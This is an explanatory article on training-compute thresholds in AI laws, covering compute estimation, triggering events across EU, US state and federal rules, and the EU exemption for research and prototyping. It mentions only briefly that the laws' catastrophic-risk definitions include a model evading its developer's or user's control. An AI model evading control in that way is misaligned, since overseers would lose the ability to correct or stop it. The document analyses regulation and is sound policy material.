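# Training-compute reporting thresholds and the exemption for research and prototyping runs

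## What is a training-compute threshold, and how is a run measured against it?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations that lawmakers use to decide which developers of artificial intelligence must give a government information about their models. If training a model takes more operations than that number, its developer has duties such as notifying an authority, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York.

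Lawmakers drafted these laws mainly with products in mind. Some of the laws exempted models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping, and others tied the main duties to release. A company can therefore train a very large model, keep it in-house, and tell the authorities little or nothing about it. How much that matters depends partly on how large such models are and which computing operations a regulator would count.

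### Training, and why lawmakers count it

A current AI model is a network with a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network data, usually text split into short pieces called tokens. It compares the network's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Each multiplication or addition in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. This total is different from computing speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. For example, an Nvidia A100 chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

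Pre-training, the first long run over a wide range of data, gives a model its general abilities. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued for measuring training compute just after a United States executive order (since revoked) and the EU AI Act had brought compute thresholds into law. Much of its argument is about timing. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a company about to train one has already booked the chips and knows for how long, so it can estimate the compute in advance. The preamble to the EU AI Act relies on the same fact. The cost of compute also rises in proportion to the amount used, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms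 without anyone having to define "small".

Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between the compute of a training run and the model's prediction error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a chart of 231 language models in which larger runs reach lower error. (Heim is also an author of this study, so the two works are not independent sources.) Models with lower error tend to have better average results across many tasks, but compute is a poor predictor of results on any single task.

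Most alternatives to training compute can be measured only too late, because capability tests require a finished model and user counts require a released one. A model that is used only inside the company never has any outside users to count.

### Two estimates of the same run

A developer can work out the total from the design of the model or from the time on the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, accept either method. The first formula is

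C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the arithmetic of a single step. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its guess, and in about twice as many operations while the computer works backwards to find how the parameter should change. One of the guidelines' examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. To reach 10^26, a developer could train a trillion parameters on nearly 17 trillion tokens. (The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For a sparse model, P should be the number of parameters that a token actually passes through.)

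The second formula is

C = N × H × U × L

with N chips, each of peak speed H, running for L seconds at a utilisation of U, the share of the peak speed that they reach in practice. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the 989 trillion that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip, and suppose 40% utilisation. The cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. That is some 69 million chip-hours, roughly $140 million at $2 each.

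The 40% utilisation and the $2 price are both assumptions. At the 50% utilisation used in the guidelines' worked examples, the same run would take 23 days and cost about $110 million. Both cost estimates cover only the chip time for one run that goes well, and exclude staff, data and earlier experiments.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and take the geometric mean (the square root of the product). Comparing the figures would also serve as a check, because the chip-based figure usually includes all the computation the chips did, so a wide gap may mean that the developer left something out of the other figure.

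The European Commission asks for less: one method of the developer's choosing, a record of the assumptions, and a best estimate within 30% either way. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold of 10^25. The margin can therefore affect whether a run close to a threshold is counted as over it. But it is too small to bring a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP under 10^25, and because lawmakers set the thresholds a factor of ten apart, most runs will not be close enough to one for the error to matter.

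Under the guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their precision. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, and this rule prevents a developer from lowering its total by discounting those operations.

### Runs that end in a product and runs that do not

The final training run is the one that produces the version a company releases. An internal run is any run whose model the company has not made available to outsiders, even if it plans to release the model the next day. Some internal runs are research runs, which are experiments or prototypes that the company does not intend to turn into a product. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff for real work, such as writing software, while outsiders have no access to it.

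Take three invented runs on the cluster above.

| Run | Training compute | Time on the cluster | Chip time at $2 an hour | What becomes of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10^24 FLOP | about 7 hours | $1.4 million | An experiment; researchers note the result and move on |
| Run B | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | about 9 days | $42 million | A prototype; the company measures it and shelves it |
| Run C | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | about 58 days | $280 million | Staff use it for six months; the company never sells it |

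Runs A and B are research runs. Run C may have begun as one, but staff have used its model for half a year, which makes it an internal deployment. By training compute alone, Run A is below both the European and American thresholds, Run B is between them, and Run C is above both.

A company with this cluster could do Run A three times a day. In a month it could repeat the run a hundred times, using 10^26 FLOP in total without training any single model that comes near a threshold.

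### What goes into the total

The European rules do not combine the compute from those hundred experiments. The EU AI Act sets its threshold in "cumulative" compute, which the European Commission interprets as compute accumulated over the history of one model. That history starts with the large pre-training run. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is treated as part of the same model and counts toward the same total. For the 10^25 threshold, developers are to count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

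The guidelines leave out compute that helps only through lessons people learn, such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. If the engineers study the shelved prototype from Run B and use what they learn to design a better model, none of Run B's 3 × 10^25 FLOP counts towards the new model. If they start the new model from Run B's parameters instead, all of it counts, because the rules include the compute behind any existing parameters that a developer merges or builds on.

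The rules are stricter for synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written. If the text is not publicly accessible, the developer must count all the operations that produced it, including those for text it never used. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on one takes about 6. A developer who keeps one sample in ten, from a generator as large as the model in training, therefore uses about 20 FLOP per parameter on generation for every 6 on training. The developer does not count a synthetic-data experiment that fails completely and whose results it discards.

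The count also excludes safety tests and evaluations, synthetic data that anyone can download, and auxiliary models such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning. In distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, it excludes the training of the larger "parent" model. If a company distilled Run C into a small product, the product's count would include the operations Run C used to write private training text for it, but not the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to make Run C.

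Erben and colleagues draw the boundary somewhat differently. They would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. Generating data that a developer could reuse for another model would not count. They test the rule on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for one good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The example is relevant to language models, which now learn partly in a similar way, by generating many attempts and training on the scores.

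Under the European rules, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Run C would be about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The rules do not simply add the two companies' compute together. If the second company neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models in the Act's upper class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

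The 10^26 threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition has no separate provision for synthetic data or failed experiments.

Heim and Koessler had advised against counting such later work. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Developers fine-tune so often that constant re-measurement seemed not to be worth the effort. That description was fair in 2024 but soon became outdated. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 in the stages after pre-training. A developer that divides its compute that way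 and uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training reaches a total of about 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds California's threshold only because the later work counts.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes rougher as developers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. A prototype trained with 3 × 10^25 operations today can do more than one trained with the same number a few years ago. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, researchers once needed models of about 34 billion parameters to get 80% right. Erben and colleagues cite work in which a model of 1.3 billion parameters rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. The small models did not show the same breadth of reasoning as the large ones, which weakens the objection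 slightly.

Heim and Koessler report estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, such improvements could give the shelved prototype, Run B, the abilities of a model trained with between 1.5 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is above the American threshold, although the run's counted compute is below it.

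A model can also do better without more training if it uses more compute when it is run, by reasoning at greater length or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that, because of this, training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. He suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length. If these illustrative numbers are even roughly right, a model trained with Run A's compute could have abilities that would otherwise take a much larger training run. Its developer would be unusually well placed to draw them out, with 100,000 chips on hand to run it.

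Defenders of thresholds mostly accept the facts but argue that compute only has to work as a first filter. Heim and Koessler would use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use capability tests and risk assessments to determine which precautions the developer must take. Ansari similarly treats it as a necessary but not sufficient pre-screen. The EU AI Act allows for errors in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold may present evidence that it does not belong among the most advanced models, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as one that does.

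This reply works better for harmless models that the filter catches than for dangerous models that it misses. A developer with a harmless model over the threshold has every reason to say so, but an authority will take a second look at a dangerous model under the threshold only if someone outside the company knows about it. Thousands of users may notice what a released model can do. For a shelved prototype or an in-house tool, the compute report may be the only signal an authority ever gets, so the filter has to be more accurate for unreleased models than its defenders usually require.

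The critics also disagree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Algorithms are improving, so a given ability takes less compute each year, which is a reason to lower it. The regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it, as Erben and colleagues recommend. They would target the 10 to 20 most advanced models and have the EU move from 10^25 to 10^26, with a review twice a year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite calls from experts and EU governments. Moving to 10^26 would leave the regulator with far fewer older products to oversee. It would also put Run B below the threshold, whether or not the research exemption applied.

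## Which laws use compute thresholds, and what starts the duty to report?

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, as did a United States executive order that is no longer in force. But a developer could have had to report a training run under the executive order without having to report on that model under California's law, because the two have different triggering events. A triggering event is the act that makes a duty fall due. It may be planning a run, starting it, crossing the threshold, using the model in-house or releasing it.

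The rows below are ordered by the event that first requires a developer to notify an authority, from earliest to latest. The European dates come from a comparison of frontier AI laws by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Instrument | Status | Threshold (FLOP) | Revenue or spending test | Triggering event | What is reported, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
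| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Planning or carrying out training | Training plans, security of the parameters and safety-test results, to the Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 10^23 as an indication of a general-purpose model; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | None | Knowing that a model will cross 10^25, or crossing it; later, placing it on the market | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; safety report to its AI Office before release |
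| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Signed; in effect from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for most duties | Developing, deploying or operating a model; internal use; release | Company details and internal-use risk summaries, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; release report, to the public |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; in effect from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for most duties | As in New York | Company details and internal-use risk summaries, to the state's emergency management agency; release report, to the public |
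| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | 10^26 | Tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Being a large developer that has started training; release | Registration and risk reports, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce; release report, to the public |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 in English-language accounts of the decree | None known | Total training compute passes the threshold | Results of risk management, to the science ministry |
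| California SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for most duties | Internal use; release | Internal-use risk summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services; release report, to the public |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | None | None | Offering a service to the public | Security assessment and algorithm filing for some services, to the internet regulator |

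South Korea's row is the least certain. The Act leaves the number to a decree, and the 10^26 figure needs checking against the Korean text before anyone relies on it. The Act's treatment of research runs needs the same check. The Act is usually described as excluding only AI for national defence or security, but its duties fall on businesses that develop and provide AI. A model that its developer doesn't provide to anyone may therefore be outside the Act even without a research exemption.

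China's measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, however small the model. They don't cover companies or research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, so a company could train a model of any size for its own staff without coming under them.

A serious incident separately triggers a duty to report. California gives a developer 15 days to report the incident, and New York and Illinois give 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

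### One number, different events

Run C from the previous section used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Staff used the model for six months, and the company never sold it. Suppose training began on 1 March and ended 58 days later, in late April.

Under Executive Order 14110, the company would have had to tell the Department of Commerce about Run C while still planning it, because the order covered companies that intended to develop such a model as well as those already training one. The order required ongoing reports on the training, on how the company protected the model's parameters from theft, and on the results of safety tests, whether or not the company meant to sell the model.

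Under California's law, the company becomes a "frontier developer" on 1 March. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines the term as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including computing power the person "intends to use". A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, but the framework need not mention Run C. A report on the model itself is due only when the company deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. The company never deploys the model from Run C, so it never publishes that report.

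The executive order and California's law both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The order used it to determine which training runs had to be reported to the government. California's law uses it mainly to determine which companies are covered, and their duty to report starts with other events. One of these is internal use of a model, for which large developers must periodically send the state summaries of the risks.

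The two-week period for giving notice in Europe can also start before training, because it runs from when the developer knows that a model will cross 10^25. For a planned run of Run C's size, the developer may know this before training starts. Whether an in-house model needs a notice depends on the Act's exemption for research, development and prototyping.

New York added a filing requirement that covers development. Under the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. It need not describe the model or its compute, although the office that receives it may ask for more information. A statement lasts two years unless the model changes owner or the details change,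 so a company could file once and start several more runs before filing again.

The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $58,000 over the 58 days of Run C's training. New York's general penalty for missing documents, up to $1 million for a first violation, may also apply. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a nearly identical filing duty, with yearly renewal.

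Small differences in wording can also change which runs count. If a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations but stops it at 6 × 10^25, it becomes a frontier developer in California on the first day, because the state's definition covers the compute a company intends to use. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill, an official version that precedes final passage, doesn't mention intended compute. Unless legislators changed the definition later, a company in Illinois could argue that it never trained a frontier model.

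New York's Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's has no such limit, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. If a company trained Run C in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco used it, New York's law would not apply, however large the model was.

### What a developer owes at release

In all three states, a frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" when it releases a model. A smaller developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable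 and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

The developer does not have to state training compute in the report. A reader can infer that the developer considers the model to be above 10^26, but not by how much.

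The developer may publish the report on the day of release, so the state may first learn about the model when customers do. By contrast, METR notes that companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, must send the AI Office a report before they place a model on the market. That report describes the model's design and abilities, explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, and sets out its safety and security measures. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies.

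California and New York do not count access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as a release, so such access does not trigger their reporting duties. The engrossed Illinois text adds "researching" to the exempt purposes. A company could therefore let outside testers use a model for months before its report is due. This rule is sensible because a report is more useful after testing, but it also means that a model can have users outside the company and still count as unreleased.

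A new report is also due when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. In California, large developers decide which modifications are substantial and explain in their frameworks how they do so. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would give that decision to a federal official, who would have 180 days to write the criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Because developers now update models so often, whoever defines the term largely determines how many reports the public gets.

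Illinois appears to require the release report from January 2027, but it does not require the framework on which the report's risk summaries depend until January 2028. This gap may matter little in practice, because a large developer covered by California's law should already have a framework.

Waiting until release lets the developer report on a finished model and its test results, whereas a notice sent before training can give little more than a plan and an estimate of compute. Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by calling for reports throughout development, so that developers would report their plans first and their test results later.

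### The tenfold gap

The American states took their threshold from the executive order. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a note by the law firm McDermott, says that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's. European negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, within months of the order. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Unlike the American threshold, which was aimed at the next generation of models, the European one therefore covered the strongest models already on the market.

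On the 100,000-chip cluster from the previous section, 10^25 operations take about three days and $14 million of chip time, a tenth of the figures for 10^26. A company could fit a run that short between larger jobs.

The executive order also had a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These specialised models need far less compute than general ones, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. None of the three state laws has an equivalent. Europe's 10^23 figure has a different purpose. The Commission's guidelines use it to indicate that a model which can generate text, speech, images or video is probably general-purpose. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Even Run A, the seven-hour experiment at 10^24, is above the 10^23 figure.

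Europe's 10^25 threshold is also more flexible than the American ones because the Commission can make exceptions in both directions. The state laws have no such process, so they cover a mediocre general-purpose model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but would not cover the most capable one in the world if it were trained with 9 × 10^25.

### How many models are above each threshold?

An exact count isn't possible from public information because many developers no longer disclose their training compute. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, but this gives only an order of magnitude.

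For 10^26, there is better evidence on the number of companies than on the number of models. METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that the state laws and the EU Act cover, which implies that at least four companies have trained or begun to train a model of that size. The number of models is probably higher, since the laws cover a company once it has one such model and most of these companies have released several generations.

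New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. These lists will be the first official count in the United States, but they will show companies, not models. A company that trains five models above the threshold and releases one will appear once, just like a company that trains and releases a single model.

### Revenue and spending tests

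The three state laws put most of their duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, so a big company cannot avoid the test by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

A developer below $500 million still has to publish the short release report and report serious incidents. It does not need to have a framework or submit summaries of risk from internal use to the state. The civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine for failing to meet their duties.

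The revenue test suits a start-up that sells a modest product, but it suits research laboratories less well. They are the companies most likely to have large unreleased models and little revenue, and the test treats them as small because money from investors is not revenue. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion, has no product and trains Run C. It is a frontier developer in California from the first day, but it does not have to report anything about the model to the state unless a serious incident occurs.

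The FRONTIER Act would partly correct this by counting spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill defines a large developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers in a further tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess their risk management continuously. The laboratory in the example would still not count as a large developer, because it has no revenue. A test based on spending alone would cover it. The EU's 10^25 threshold applies regardless of a developer's revenue.

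### Who can change the numbers

The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The 10^23 figure is easier to change because the Commission only has to revise its guidelines.

California's compute threshold is set in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, and send recommendations to the legislature. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited public comments until the end of May 2026. The state's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the January deadline but no completed report yet.

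Among other factors, the department must weigh whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Developers can readily predict coverage from a compute threshold, but outsiders can't easily verify it when a model stays in-house, because they have no product to examine and must rely on the company's figure. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, which could move California's threshold closer to another government's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats which companies the law should cover as a decision California has yet to make.

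In New York, the office that runs the scheme can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. This lets it ask for more information about training without waiting for the legislature, although the 10^26 definition is in the statute. From 2028, the office must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends. Illinois requires a similar report from 2029.

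Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so if more efficient training let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could lower the compute threshold.

### Status of the state laws and the federal bills

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and became the first state to require independent audits. The audits begin in 2028 and check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

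Federal legislation could preempt all three laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office says this clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would set its own rules for registration, release reports and incidents at the same 10^26 threshold.

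In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of certain models. As of 14 September 2026, the negotiators had published no text and Congress had passed neither bill.

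CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, found that governments agree on the broad outline of such laws but disagree on key definitions and scope. The two federal proposals differ in scope. The reported Senate power concerns the release of a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use as well, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the FRONTIER Act's power would apply to a model like Run C, which never reaches release.

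## What does the EU exemption for research, development and prototyping cover?

The EU AI Act exempts research in several places, and the wording varies. The exemption clearly applies to an experiment that a company runs, measures and shelves. It is much less clear whether it applies to a model like Run C, which the company never sells but its staff use for real work.

The Act distinguishes a model (the trained network) from an AI system, which combines a model with the software people need to use it, such as a chat window or a program that lets the model run code. A company places a model or system on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". The definition of putting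 into service refers to systems but not models. Article 2(1) likewise applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the market, and to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service.

### The wording of the exemption

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Developers of excluded models therefore have none of the duties for general-purpose models, including the stricter duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP. The exclusion has no compute or time limit.

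Whether the exclusion covers a model that nobody outside the company can access depends on how the company uses it. A company that only measures a prototype is using it for research. If the company's lawyers draft contracts with the same prototype, they are using it for legal work, and the exclusion no longer fits easily. It is also unclear what "before" market placement means for a model that is never placed on the market. Such a model might remain in that period indefinitely, or the exclusion might only postpone the duties for models the company means to release and not apply to those it means to keep.

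Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts activities rather than models. It covers research, testing and development work on a system or model until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The work need not be scientific, as Recital 25 extends the exemption to "product-oriented" research. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, which help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies to exempt work.

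In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, Pistillo (2026) points out that Article 2(8) doesn't define the exempt activities. They might include everything from planning an experiment to pre-training and fine-tuning, or only some of these steps. Either way, the exemption ends when the developer puts the resulting system into service.

Article 2(6) is the only article that can still exempt a model after people have started using it. It applies to systems and models that a developer has both built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Under Recital 25, any other system remains subject to the Act even if people do research with it, so a company can't exempt a general-purpose model just by giving it to its scientists.

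Recital 109 is looser, because it exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this conflicts with Article 2(6), which would then prevail. He leaves open whether the exemption covers a general-purpose model inside a system that a company built only for science. Because the article refers to systems "or" models, the system might be exempt but not the model.

Recital 97 explains when the duties for general-purpose models begin, and both sides of the debate over in-house use can rely on it. Its main points are:

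- The duties start once the developer has placed the model on the market.
- If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply if a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
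- Models with systemic risk, the Act's upper class, should always be subject to the relevant duties.
- The definition leaves out models that a company uses before market placement for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

The word "sole" appears in the recital but not in Article 3(63). This difference would matter for a prototype that a company studies but also uses to write its software. The article alone might exempt that model, but the recital's wording would not.

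### A notice that can fall due before training ends

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or the provider learns that it will. Recital 112 justifies the early deadline by pointing out that companies book their chips in advance.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider estimates total training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider sends a notice. If it is below, the provider monitors its compute for the rest of the model's life, in case later training takes the total over the threshold. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider estimated it.

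If the company behind Run C makes its estimate on 1 March, the day training starts, its notice is due by 15 March, about six weeks before training ends.

This deadline is hard to reconcile with the exemption. On 15 March the company is still developing the model and has neither placed it on the market nor put it into service. If Article 2(8) applies literally, the work is outside the Act. If Article 3(63) applies literally, the model isn't a general-purpose model yet. On either reading, no provider would ever owe a notice before release, and the words in Article 52 about models that *will* cross the threshold would have almost no purpose.

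The provisions fit together better if the early notice applies only to models that a company intends to release. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and also places it on the market, which supports this reading. One passage in the European Commission's FAQ also supports it, describing the duty as notifying the AI Office about models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". But another passage in the FAQ refers to notifying the Commission when developing such a model and doesn't mention release.

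If the exemption depends on a company's intentions, the company may be the only one that knows whether it owes a notice. A company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and hasn't decided whether to sell it could honestly call the run research. The guidelines require notice once a provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, but they set no equivalent test for how likely a release must be.

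If a provider wrongly treats a model as exempt and doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider. The provider's duties then date from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A provider may instead notify and argue that its model shouldn't be classified as one with systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept an argument that the provider's safety measures have removed the risk, and it might well treat keeping the model in-house as one of those measures.

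Under the guidelines, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks before important decisions. As with the compute count, that life starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer later does to the model.

Under earlier drafts of the guidelines, a developer that changed its own model using more than a third of the original compute would have created a distinct model, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a law firm's briefing. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the final version applies this test only to changes by other companies. A company that keeps retraining an in-house model therefore has one model whose total compute keeps growing, and it can't stay under 10^25 FLOP by splitting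 the training into stages.

The lifecycle rule determines how long a provider's duties last, but not whether a company with an unreleased model has any. The guidelines quote the research exclusion in their section on what counts as a general-purpose model, but don't explain there when research ends. According to a footnote in that section, the Commission first proposed a different figure for general-purpose models and moved to 10^23 FLOP after reconsidering its examples. Several of the examples below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and non-profit organisations that had trained them only for research, and the Commission thought such models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. This gives universities some reassurance but is little help to a company with a prototype a thousand times larger.

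### The case for covering in-house use

Pistillo argues that the Act generally does apply when a company uses its own AI in-house. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier memorandum that makes the same case. (Apollo is an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.)

He first argues that when a company gives its staff access to an AI system, it is supplying that system for its own use, which is part of the definition of putting into service. The Act doesn't define "supply", but in other EU product laws it means making something available. The definition of an AI system also doesn't distinguish between employees and customers. He concludes that if any of the staff are in the EU, the company has put the system into service there.

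He then has to extend the argument from the system to the model, since the duties that matter most for a large run apply to general-purpose models. A model can't write software or run experiments without an interface, access to files, tools for running code and computing power. Once a company adds these, it has built the model into a system. Under Recital 97, if the company puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The company then has the duties of a provider, even if no customer has ever seen the model.

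In Run C, the company finishes training in late April, connects the model to its code base in May and gives engineers in its Dublin office access. On this argument, it has then put a system into service in the EU and placed the model on the market, so it must document the model. Because training used far more than 10^25 FLOP, the company must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

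Pistillo offers two further ways the Act could apply to systems. Article 2(1)(b) covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, which could include the Dublin engineers. Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, so a company that runs its system in California could come under the Act by sending the research results to staff in Paris. But the Act's heaviest duties for systems concern listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a tool for writing code probably isn't one of them. Without the link from system to model in Recital 97, the company would therefore have little to report.

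He also considers a broader reading of "placing on the market". The term requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, which an EU regulation on deforestation defines to include use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act used the same definition, in-house use would directly count as placing on the market. He finds this reading less convincing because it would remove nearly all the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

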